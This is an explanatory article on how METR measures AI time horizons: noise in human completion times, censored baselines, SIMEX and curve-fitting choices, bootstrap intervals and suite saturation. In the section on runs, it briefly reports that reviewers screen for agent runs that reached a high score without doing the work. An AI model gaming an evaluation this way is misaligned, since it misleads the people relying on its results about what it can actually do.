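METR treats each recorded time as the task's true length multiplied by a random factor. The true length is the geometric mean of the times a very large group of baseliners would take. The random factor is lognormal, so a person is as likely to take twice the true length as half of it. This factor covers everything that differs from one baseline to the next, such as the person's speed and their luck in finding the right approach.

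METR measured the noise in human times by comparing the successful times of different baseliners on the same task. The natural logarithms of single times had a standard deviation of 0.78. For some tasks, METR had both a researcher's estimate and later baselines, and the estimates had a standard deviation of 1.05.

On a bell curve, 80% of values lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the middle. For a single baseline, the standard deviation is 0.78 in natural logarithms, and 1.28 × 0.78 is 1.0. This means 80% of baselines fall within a factor of 2.7 of the true length, which METR rounds to 3. For estimates, the factor is 3.8, or roughly 4.

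Averaging helps because slow and fast people partly cancel out. The standard deviation falls with the square root of the number of baselines, so four baselines halve it to 0.39 and narrow the factor to 1.65. For a task with a true length of two hours, the ranges are:

| Source of the recorded time | Standard deviation of log time | 80% fall within a factor of | Range for a 2-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
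| One estimate | 1.05 | 3.8 | 31 minutes to 7.7 hours |
| One baseline | 0.78 | 2.7 | 44 minutes to 5.4 hours |
| Two baselines | 0.55 | 2.0 | 59 minutes to 4.1 hours |
| Four baselines | 0.39 | 1.65 | 73 minutes to 3.3 hours |
| Sixteen baselines | 0.20 | 1.3 | 93 minutes to 2.6 hours |

Only successful attempts enter METR's average, so if two of four people fail, the range is the one for two baselines.

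The 1.05 may be too low for the tasks where estimates matter most. METR could calculate it only from tasks that someone had completed, but relies on estimates mainly for tasks that no one has. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* distrusts the estimates for the contributor's own task because METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version and 10 hours for the hard one. With errors of the size METR measured, two independent estimates would show a reversal at least this large about one time in five, even if the hard version really takes twice as long as the easy one.

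### Flatter success curves

Random errors in human times make an AI system look less consistent than it is. Suppose a system completes every task with a true length under one hour and fails every longer one. Its success rate, plotted against true length, drops from 100% to 0% at one hour.

Now suppose that each recorded length comes from one baseline. Some 40-minute tasks went to slow people and were recorded as 2-hour tasks, which the system can do. Some 90-minute tasks went to fast people and were recorded as 30-minute tasks, which it can't do. If the suite's tasks are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, the system's success rate will now fall gradually instead of suddenly, from about 81% on tasks recorded as 30 minutes to 50% at one hour and 19% at two hours.

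Noise leaves the system's measured 50% horizon at one hour but cuts its measured 80% horizon from one hour to 31 minutes. With four baselines per task, the measured 80% horizon would be 43 minutes. Noise also makes the 80% horizons in METR's real data too short. METR roughly estimates that they should be about 20% longer, but it can't rule out anything from no change to 50% longer.

### Exaggerated long tasks

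In the middle of a suite, overestimates and underestimates tend to balance. For example, the tasks recorded as two hours may include both a 1-hour task and a 4-hour task. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones that METR overestimated, because the suite has no even longer tasks that METR could have underestimated.

Suppose ten tasks each have a true length of eight hours and one expert estimate. With a standard deviation of 1.05, the highest of the ten estimates would typically be about 40 hours and the lowest about 1.6. An AI system that completed the task with the highest estimate would get credit for 40 hours of work when the true length was eight. If each task had four baselines instead, the highest recorded time would typically be about 15 hours.

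This error mainly affects the measured horizons of the best AI systems, since weaker ones fail the longest tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 was the first system whose horizon depended heavily on those tasks. According to Cotra, METR's suite had 19 software tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. If several of those tasks actually take five or six hours, its estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours is too high.

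### Errors that all the times share

More baselines do not correct an error that shifts every recorded time in the same direction. METR thinks newcomers' times overstate how long experts take in their daily work. If so, timing a hundred more newcomers would make the average more precise, but it would still be too high.

An error shared by all the human times multiplies every horizon by the same amount. ErnestScribbler tested a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people and found that it moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A system with a published horizon of two hours could have a true horizon anywhere from 52 minutes to 4.6 hours. Such an error would arise if, for example, METR had recruited people who were all one standard deviation faster or slower than the skilled workers they were meant to represent.

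### Baseliners who gave up

A person who stops after six hours without finishing still shows that the task can take longer than six hours. Statisticians call such an observation censored, because they know only that the full time exceeds some value. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. If they left those patients out, they would greatly underestimate survival times.

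METR leaves out its failed baselines because many failed for reasons unrelated to the task. In *Time horizon limitations*, METR (2026) acknowledges that treating the hours spent on them as lower limits on completion time would raise its estimates of task length.

For example, suppose five people attempt a task. Three finish, in 2, 3 and 5 hours, and the other two give up after 6 and 8 hours. The recorded time is the geometric mean of the three successful times, which is 3.1 hours. If all five had carried on until they finished, the two who gave up would have been the slowest, so the median would be 5 hours, over 60% longer than the recorded time.

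Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with censored times, uses all five attempts. It estimates the task's true length as the value that makes it most likely that three attempts would finish at those times and two would still be unfinished after 6 and 8 hours. With METR's standard deviation of 0.78, the estimate is 5.3 hours.

The method handles some irrelevant failures well. If a baseliner quits a 3-hour task after 10 minutes to try a better-paid one, the attempt shows only that the task can take more than 10 minutes, which hardly changes the result. Other failures would distort its estimates. A person who lacks a necessary skill may work for eight hours without making progress, and those hours are little evidence of how long a skilled person needs. The method can also underestimate times, because people who can tell that they are far from finishing are more likely to quit,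 and their full times would then be even longer than it assumes.

Leaving out failures has little effect on short tasks and a large effect on long ones, because time limits mostly stop people on long tasks. The next table shows what an eight-hour limit alone would do if everyone worked until they finished or ran out of time, again with a standard deviation of 0.78:

| True length | Share who finish within 8 hours | Recorded length |
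|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 96% | 1.9 hours |
| 4 hours | 81% | 3.1 hours |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4.3 hours |
| 16 hours | 19% | 5.2 hours |

The longest task takes eight times as long as the shortest, but its recorded length is less than three times the shortest task's. METR's real data should be less distorted, because METR uses an expert's estimate when too few people succeed. The suite may therefore understate the length of long tasks that a few fast people finished and overstate the length of some of the long tasks that experts estimated.

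METR's March note listed failed baselines as a problem it had not addressed. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, posted in November 2026, included them, which raised horizons by 28% to 47%. An increase of this size is not surprising, since about half of the longer baselines in METR's original suite were failures. How much of it to accept depends on how many people failed because the task was long, which we can't tell from a list of attempt times.

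### Capping the longest tasks

METR tried two corrections for noise in its task lengths. The simpler one capped every length at eight hours. METR chose eight because it had good reason to believe that several tasks really take at least that long.

The cap reduced the 50% horizons of recent AI models by 10% to 15%. Older models' horizons and the 80% horizons changed less. Shortening tasks can only shorten horizons, so some reduction was inevitable. METR takes the small size of the change as a sign that the long horizons are not the result of hugely overestimating how long a few tasks take people.

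A cap removes only part of the error. A task that takes two hours but is estimated at six keeps that estimate. Some horizons also remained above eight hours, longer than any task left in the data. Those values are extrapolated from the fitted curve, so the capped data aren't enough to distinguish a 9-hour horizon from a 15-hour one with any confidence.

### Estimating the horizon without noise

METR cannot remove the noise from its human times, but it can add more and measure how the horizon changes. If extra noise makes a horizon longer, the noise already in the data has probably made it longer too. A method called SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate") uses this idea to correct the estimate.

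METR applied it in four steps:

1. It multiplied each human time by a random factor, using the standard deviations it had measured: 1.05 for estimates, and 0.78 divided by the square root of the number of successes for baselined tasks. It left the seconds-long SWAA tasks unchanged.
2. It did this 200 times for each of several amounts of extra noise and recalculated the horizons each time.
3. It fitted a curve to the results, of the form horizon with extra noise = observed horizon × e^(βλ). Here λ (lambda) is the amount of extra noise, with 1 meaning as much again as the data already contain, and β is how strongly the horizon responds.
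4. It extended the curve back to λ = −1, the point at which the added noise would cancel the original noise.

For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's usual calculation gave a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and SIMEX reduced it by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. By the same curve, doubling the noise would raise the observed horizon by about 57%, to nearly 19 hours.

The last step is the weak one, because METR has data only for added noise and has to assume that the same curve holds when noise is removed. Also, when METR added about as much noise as the data already contained, the horizon did not change in some simulations and rose by 150% in others. METR concludes that correcting for noise could lower the best models' horizons by anywhere from 0 to 60%.

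METR repeated the exercise with other ways of fitting the success curve, and also without the 34 tasks that it has published:

| Way of fitting the curve | Opus 4.6, all tasks | Change | Opus 4.6, private tasks only | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's usual fit | 7 h 38 min | −36% | 5 h 20 min | −26% |
| Same slope for every AI model | 7 h 51 min | −6% | 5 h 36 min | −3% |
| Weibull curve, from survival analysis | 6 h 49 min | −39% | 5 h 13 min | −30% |

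The correction for noise hardly changed the fit in which all AI models share one slope, probably because much of the error from noise comes from flattening the curve. A flatter curve can push a model's 50% horizon beyond the longest tasks if that model has its own slope, but a shared slope is also constrained by the other models' results. The shared-slope fit gave a shorter horizon than the other fits before the correction and a similar one after it. This agreement is modest evidence that the usual 12-hour figure is too high, though all three rows depend on the same assumptions about the size of the noise.

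SIMEX did not substantially change the 50% horizon for AI models before Opus 4.5. Those models were far enough from the end of the suite for overestimates and underestimates to balance.

### Why the trend is more reliable than the horizons

An error that scales every human time by the same factor cancels out when researchers compare AI systems. GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of 2 seconds, and o3's was about 110 minutes. That is 3,300 times as long, or between 11 and 12 doublings. If every human time were too short by a factor of 2.3, the corrected horizons would be 4.6 seconds and 4.2 hours, but the ratio between them and the doubling time would stay the same.

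An error of a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at seven months per doubling, it would shift a forecast of when AI will reach a one-month horizon by about eight months. That is fairly small for a trend that covers six years, but very large for someone deciding whether a particular system can do a four-hour job today. In *Time horizon limitations*, Thomas Kwa wrote that the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, published as 4 hours 49 minutes, could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5.

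Random errors also have little effect on the trend. Each horizon depends on many tasks, so the errors partly cancel, and those that remain affect AI systems of similar ability in much the same way. Kwa and colleagues multiplied every task length by a random factor based on the spread of real baselines, and repeated this 10,000 times. According to the later METR note, the added noise made very little difference to the results.

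ErnestScribbler's broader set of changes, which included failed attempts, moved the doubling time by less than 10%, so a doubling time of seven months would stay between 6.3 and 7.7 months. The confidence intervals on the horizons widened by only 14% despite the large timing errors, because they were already wide. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the timing.

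Errors that grow with task length can change the estimated doubling time, but only slightly over a long period. METR's tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If the longest tasks are recorded as twice their true length, and the error shrinks steadily to nothing for the shortest, the recorded range is 14.3 doublings. A true doubling time of seven months would then be estimated as 6.5 months.

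Over a short period, the same error can greatly change the estimated doubling time. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its horizon was about 12 hours compared with about five. Taken literally, those figures imply that the horizon was doubling every two months. If the SIMEX correction for Opus 4.6 is right and the five-hour figure needs no correction, the horizon rose only to 7.6 hours and the doubling time was about four months. Timing errors on the suite's longest tasks could therefore make progress appear to accelerate even if the long-run trend is sound.

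The choice of baseliners could bias the trend in the opposite direction, making progress look slower than it was. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than its usual baseliners would have taken. For example, suppose that horizons really grow from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, doubling every four months. If the people who did the longest tasks were twice as fast as the usual baseliners, the recorded growth would be from 1 hour to 8 hours, and the doubling time would appear to be 5.3 months.

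ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test for this bias. If enough people worked on both short and long tasks, records of who attempted which task would let analysts separate each person's speed from the length of the task, as van der Linden's equation does for exams. For new baselines, METR could assign qualified people to tasks at random.

Even a modest bias of this kind could affect forecasts. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four trends of different shapes to the same METR data and found that they matched it about equally well. The trends are similar for past dates but diverge sharply for future ones, so a length-dependent error too small to change the long-run doubling time much could still change which trend appears to fit best.

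## Turning human times into a time horizon

METR calculates an AI system's time horizon from human completion times and the system's passes and failures on the same tasks. It fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to human completion time, then finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. The fitting method has little effect on the result when the system fails most of the suite's longest tasks, but it can change the horizon by a factor of two when the system passes most of them.

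### From runs to success rates

METR first gives the AI model an agent program, which supplies tools and manages the model's work. METR chooses and adjusts this program on a small set of practice tasks, so that avoidable faults don't count against the model. The agent then attempts every task in the suite several times, because it can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Kwa and colleagues used eight runs per task, while METR now describes six, or about 1,000 runs in total.

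Each run counts as a pass or a failure, with no partial credit. On an HCAST task, the agent passes if it reaches the same target score the baseliners had to reach. Before calculating anything, METR's reviewers look for runs where the agent got a high score without doing the work, and they check whether the token limit was too low. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

For each task, METR now has a human time and a success rate, such as 2 hours and four passes out of eight.

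### The success curve

METR assumes that an AI system's success rate falls with task length along an S-shaped logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human completion time of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve (a different quantity from the β in van der Linden's equation). When a task is as long as the horizon, t/h is 1 and p is 1/2, whatever the value of β.

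The formula is easier to follow in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. An 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1, and a 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1. Rearranging the formula gives

p / (1 − p) = (h/t)^β

so each doubling of task length divides the odds by 2^β. Taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line, in which the logarithm of the odds falls steadily as the logarithm of human time rises.

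The 80% horizon is the task length at which the odds are 4. Setting (h/t)^β equal to 4 and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Suppose an AI system has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a β of 0.8. Then 1/β is 1.25, and (1/4)^1.25 is about 0.177, so the 80% horizon is about 21 minutes. For an 8-hour task, t/h is 4 and 4^0.8 is about 3.03, so the chance of success is 1/4.03, or 25%. The same formula gives the rest of the curve:

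| Human completion time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 21 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 64% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 36% |
| 8 hours | 25% |
| 16 hours | 16% |

A flatter curve puts the 80% horizon further below the 50% horizon. The same system, with its 50% horizon of 2 hours, would have an 80% horizon of 12 minutes if β were 0.6 and 30 minutes if β were 1. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.77 and 1.

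The formula also gives a 99% horizon, which is 23 seconds for the system in the table. METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, which are hard to design and time, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

### Finding the curve that fits

METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Suppose an AI system passes six of eight runs on a 30-minute task, four of eight on a 2-hour task and two of eight on an 8-hour task. A curve with an h of 120 minutes and a β of 0.79 matches all three success rates exactly. With an h of 60 minutes and a similar β, the same results would be less than half as probable.

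Maximum likelihood penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. A failure that the curve gave a 1 in 1,000 chance counts against it as much as ten failures that it gave a 1 in 2 chance. A few unexpected failures on easy tasks can therefore change the whole curve.

METR also gives less weight to tasks that belong to large families of similar tasks. Its January 2026 suite has 228 tasks in 79 families, which range in size from one task to 20. An AI system that can build one crossword puzzle can probably build the next, so 16 crossword tasks are much weaker evidence than 16 unrelated ones. METR gives each task a weight of 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. Each task in a family of 16 gets a weight of a quarter, so the family counts as much as four tasks that are each the only one in their family. According to METR's March 2026 research note, removing these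 weights changes the horizons by less than 10%.

### How METR calculates the interval

If METR had written a different set of tasks of the same kind, it would have measured a somewhat different horizon. METR estimates how different by resampling its own data, a technique called the bootstrap. It works in three stages:

1. METR draws task families at random until it has as many as in the real suite. It can draw the same family more than once, so some families appear twice or three times and others not at all.
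2. Within each family drawn, it draws tasks in the same way.
3. Within each task drawn, it draws runs in the same way.

METR then fits the curve to this artificial data set and records the horizon. Kwa and colleagues repeated this process 10,000 times. The confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling whole families matters because results within a family are correlated. If METR resampled only single runs, the interval would reflect only how results vary when the AI system repeats the same tasks, and it would be much too narrow. According to METR, the choice of tasks often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in each direction.

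Adding more long tasks to the suite narrows the interval around the horizon. On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes, with an interval from 110 to 1,268. On the January 2026 suite, which has about twice as many tasks of eight hours or more, its horizon was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729.

Each AI model's time horizon has a wide interval, but comparisons between models are less uncertain. Kwa and colleagues found that models tend to pass the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.73. A suite that happens to contain easy 2-hour tasks therefore raises every model's horizon, and the order of the models changes less than the horizons do.

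### What a 50% horizon does not mean

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can pass some 2-hour tasks every time and fail others every time. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 passed every run on about a third of them, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

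The difference matters to anyone who can check the output and try again. If every task had an even chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 88% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, and an even chance on the tasks with mixed results, that figure would be only about 63%, and more attempts could never raise it above two-thirds. We can't predict which third a new task belongs to from how long it takes humans.

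METR's tasks are mostly software work, so a 2-hour horizon also does not mean that an AI system can do half of all the mental work that takes people two hours. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so the same system might have a horizon of minutes on one kind of work and days on another. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, which involve working with other people and toward goals that no program can score. AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program runs a fixed set of checks.

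Data from AI companies suggest that the gap can be large. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a comparison by the writer and investor Ramez Naam, based on internal figures that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published. At 80% success, Naam put the horizon on real work at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were roughly 5 and 11 hours, or 33 and 41 times longer. The 16-minute figure includes an adjustment by Naam, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's in many ways, so the comparison can't show which difference matters most.

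### How the choice of curve affected Claude Opus 4.6

The method works best when a suite contains tasks much longer and much shorter than an AI system's horizon. In a March 2026 note, METR examined Claude Opus 4.6 in detail because the model had the longest horizon at the time, 11 hours 59 minutes, and METR had few tasks longer than that and none over 30 hours.

METR's figures for Opus 4.6 correspond to a β of about 0.6, which gives a flat curve that predicts Opus 4.6 would still pass about 37% of 30-hour tasks. The suite therefore has no tasks long enough to show where the success rate approaches zero, and the upper part of the curve depends on the shape METR assumes.

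#### Failures on trivial tasks

AI models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them. To see how much this mattered, METR counted all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. Its 50% horizon then fell from 12 hours to 9, although its record had only improved.

The fall comes from the shape of the logistic curve. A steep curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so even a few such failures make the maximum-likelihood fit much flatter. A flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without the failures on short tasks, the fitted curve was steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon to 9 hours and nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over 2 hours.

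One possible remedy is to cap the predicted success rate. METR tried multiplying every prediction by 0.995, which leaves at least a 1-in-200 chance of failure on any task. The idea came partly from research showing that people fail trivial tasks about 0.5% to 1% of the time.

#### One slope for all AI models

Another remedy is the shared-slope fit, which gives every AI model the same β instead of its own.

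METR compared the fits by how well they predicted results they had not seen. It removed one AI model's results on one task family, fitted the curve to the rest, predicted the missing results, and repeated this for every family. The shared slope did best on both of METR's measures of error. Nguyen and Fithian ran a similar test with 12 measures, and the shared slope beat METR's usual fit on 11 of them. (They then improved on it by letting the curve bend.)

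#### Public and private tasks

METR keeps most of its tasks private so that developers cannot train AI models on them, but 34 of the 228 are public. Leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by no more than 5% to 10% for most models, but cuts it by 40% for Opus 4.6, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of this fall comes from RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public and all rated at eight hours. These are the four on which Claude Opus 4.5 had not already passed every run:

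| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small chat model by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Write a program in Rust that uses an AI model to solve coding problems | 25% | 100% |
| Predict the best settings for a large training run from small ones | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a damaged language model | 50% | 100% |

If Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6 on these tasks, the private tasks would give the fairer result. Anthropic told METR that it had not, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. METR thinks the scores are legitimate because Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other tasks that involve improving a measured result. The RE-Bench tasks make up five of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so a model that is especially good at that one kind of work can gain several hours of time horizon.

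#### One set of results, several horizons

METR's note gives horizons after a correction for timing noise, along with the percentage by which the correction changed each one. Working back from those figures gives the approximate horizons for Opus 4.6 before the correction:

| Way of fitting the curve | 50% horizon, all tasks | 80% horizon, all tasks | 50% horizon, private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
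| METR's usual fit | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 7.2 hours |
| With a ceiling on reliability | 11.2 hours | 77 minutes | 7.0 hours |
| Same slope for every AI model | 8.4 hours | 96 minutes | 5.8 hours |
| Weibull curve, from survival analysis | 11.2 hours | 68 minutes | 7.5 hours |

The 50% horizon ranges from 5.8 to 12 hours, within the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. An estimate of about 8 hours is better supported than 12, because the shared slope predicts unseen results best and METR has no evidence that the public tasks are compromised. The choice matters less for other AI models, whose horizons were further below the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

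#### The error corrected in March 2026

Until March 2026, METR's published horizons contained a similar mistake. When METR's software searched for the most probable h and β, it subtracted a penalty that grew with the square of β. This technique, called regularization, is used to stop a fit from following the quirks of a small data set. In this case the penalty had no good justification, and it made every curve slightly too flat.

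A curve that is too flat makes the 50% horizon too long for strong AI models and too short for weak ones. A strong model passes most of the suite, so its curve starts high and falls to 50% near the end of the data, and flattening the curve moves that point towards longer tasks. A weak model fails most of the suite, and flattening its curve moves the 50% point towards shorter tasks. The 80% horizons were generally too short for all the models.

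Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Opus 4.6's fell from about 14 hours 30 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes. The penalty lengthened the horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones, so it would also have made progress look slightly faster than it was.

### From horizons to a doubling time

To measure progress, METR plots each leading AI model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against the model's release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. METR calculates the horizons without using release dates, so the calculation does not force them to grow exponentially.

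Kwa and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 207 days, with an interval from 166 to 240, in the current version of their paper. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. The closeness of the two figures suggests that the rate of progress does not depend much on the level of reliability, although the horizons themselves do. METR also tried other trends and found that regular doubling fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than growth by a fixed number of minutes per year.

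#### The January 2026 suite

In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, including 73 new ones. It remeasured 14 of the 33 AI models that had horizons on the old suite. Some of the others were no longer available, and some had been well behind the best models when they came out.

| AI model | Horizon on the original suite | Horizon on the January 2026 suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
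| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose, so measured progress became faster:

| AI models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, January 2026 suite |
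|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure stayed the same partly because METR reused the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. For models released since 2023, the change is large. The horizon grows 4.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 165 days, and 6.9-fold if it doubles every 131 days. These figures predate the correction of March 2026.

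At the same time, METR changed the software that runs the agents, but this explains little of the difference. On the new suite, o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new. METR thinks a more likely cause is that the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, because it had no strict rule for choosing tasks. The intervals for the old and new doubling times overlap, but the change is still larger than one would expect, because the two suites share most of their tasks.

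### When AI models pass the longest tasks

A suite is saturated when the best AI models pass so many of its tasks that their results no longer show which model is better. METR's suite was close to this point in February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out. The upper end of the interval for that model's horizon, 66 hours, is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite. METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. It later listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a horizon, though it says that it sometimes skips models for lack of time.

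For the next test, in June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to look for an upper limit on the model's abilities, rather than to estimate a time horizon. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR could not set a limit. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread detailed instructions on difficult tasks and, in an open-ended research task, focus on the wrong measures of success.

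Writing longer tasks would extend the range, but very long tasks may differ in kind from shorter ones. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully share the job of fixing one bug, while a month-long software project can often be divided among a team. An AI system that reliably handles two-week tasks might therefore complete much longer projects by splitting them up, which would make its time horizon much less meaningful. One of Cotra's colleagues suggested measuring such projects by how long a large team would take. Cotra doubts that most projects divide so cleanly, because people work better when they understand the whole project, and planning how to divide a six-month project could take two months.

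METR added much longer tasks in the update that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November 2026. According to Faisal, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon of the best models doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year.

These values agree roughly with the earlier record. If the horizon had grown from Opus 4.6's 12 hours at that rate, it would have reached 40 hours about six months later, in August 2026. Forecasts were less accurate. In January, Cotra expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, and in March she raised the estimate to over 100 hours. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated from their trend that the horizon would reach one month, or 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If it doubled every 3.6 months from 40 hours in November 2026,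 it would reach 167 hours around the middle of 2027.

The new horizons are less well supported than the old ones in one respect, because most of the human times in the enlarged suite are estimates. Part of the faster growth could therefore come from overestimating how long the longest tasks take humans.

AI models did much worse on the update's open-ended tasks. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed tests good enough to use, but they rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the test-design task. Every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. Newsroom America reports that AI models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has too few open-ended tasks to predict how fast AI models will improve on them.

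## Checking that longer tasks are harder for AI

METR's method can produce a time horizon for almost any collection of tasks with human completion times, even one in which long tasks are barely harder for AI than short ones. Researchers therefore have to check the link between time and AI difficulty separately. Nguyen and Fithian propose two tests. The first, predictiveness, is whether human completion time predicts how often AI models succeed. The second, comparability, is whether multiplying the time by the same factor always adds the same amount of AI difficulty, so that going from 3 minutes to 30 adds as much as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's software tasks pass the first test well and the second only in part. In other kinds of work, time can be a good predictor of AI success or almost useless.

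*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), in which METR announced the time horizon, gives a reason to expect longer tasks to be harder for AI. AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills and knowledge needed for single steps. If that is right, tasks with more steps should take people longer, and agents should fail at them more often.

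A horizon is misleading when completion time is a poor predictor of success. Suppose an AI model passes 52% of 2-minute tasks and 45% of 30-minute tasks, and its success rate falls steadily with the logarithm of task length. Its 50% horizon is about 4 minutes. A second model that does three percentage points better at every length has a horizon of about 14 minutes. That is more than three times as long, but someone using both models would hardly notice a difference.

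Increases in time horizon may not be comparable even when human completion time predicts AI success well over the whole scale. Difficulty may rise steeply over one range of task lengths and hardly at all over another, so a tenfold increase in horizon would be a much larger advance in the first range than in the second.

### Refitting METR's data

In its usual fit, METR assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks without that assumption. They replaced the straight line between log time and difficulty with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces that can be steep in some places and flat in others. They required only that difficulty never fall as time rises, and they used one spline for all the AI models. METR had earlier tried a separate spline for each model, but these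 predicted no better than straight lines, probably because each curve had too little data.

Their second fit also estimates the difficulty of each task from the AI results, as in item response theory:

log-odds of success = a − b × d

d = f(log T) + family effect + task effect

Here a is the AI model's ability, d is the task's difficulty, and b is a constant that all the AI models share. T is the human completion time, and f is the spline, which converts time into expected difficulty. The family effect makes all the tasks in a family harder or easier together, and the task effect accounts for differences specific to one task. Two tasks with the same human completion time can therefore differ in difficulty, and the fit estimates by how much.

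The second fit also accounts for an AI model's repeated runs on one task tending to have the same result. If the runs were independent, as the simpler fits assume, all of a model's runs on a task would match about 60% of the time. They matched 83% of the time, so eight runs on one task are much weaker evidence than single runs on eight different tasks.

In both fits, difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost in a straight line elsewhere. The refit most affected six AI models whose horizons METR had estimated at between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of their new horizons fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, whose horizons are far above the flat range, the old and new curves were nearly the same.

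The flat range may be partly due to the time baseliners spent reading instructions, which made up much of the recorded time on short tasks. Two tasks recorded as 5 and 15 minutes may therefore differ much less in the work they require than in recorded time.

### Plots that show where time stops working

A single correlation would hide a flat range like this one. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing two plots alongside any time horizon.

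The first plot shows every task's human time against its estimated AI difficulty, with the spline drawn through the points. A dashed reference line shows how steep the relationship would be if time accounted for half of the variation in difficulty. Over METR's whole suite, the spline's steepness compares well with the line's, but between 2 and 30 minutes the spline is much flatter. The plot also shows whether the slope changes along the scale, which is the test of comparability.

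The second plot shows each AI model's estimated success rate against its release date, with one curve for each of seven task lengths from 15 seconds to 16 hours. Widely spaced curves mean that success depends on task length. The curves for 4-minute and 15-minute tasks run close together, so an AI model with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon have similar success rates at every task length.

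A curve that can bend usually matches existing data better than a straight line, even if the bends only reflect noise. Like METR, Nguyen and Fithian therefore tested their fits on results left out of the fitting, holding back about a fifth of the 79 task families at a time.

They scored the predictions in four ways. One was the Brier score, the square of the gap between the predicted chance and the result. For a forecast of 80%, the penalty is 0.04 if the AI model passes and 0.64 if it fails. Another was the log score, which gives a larger penalty for confident mistakes. The other two scored the 50% and 80% horizons directly. The 50% horizon, for example, loses points whenever the AI model fails a shorter task or passes a longer one. Combining the four scores with three ways of weighting task families gave 12 measures.

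Both new fits beat the shared-slope fit on all 12. The advantage came largely from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual models it was too small to distinguish from chance. The evidence for the bend therefore comes from the pooled results of all 26 models.

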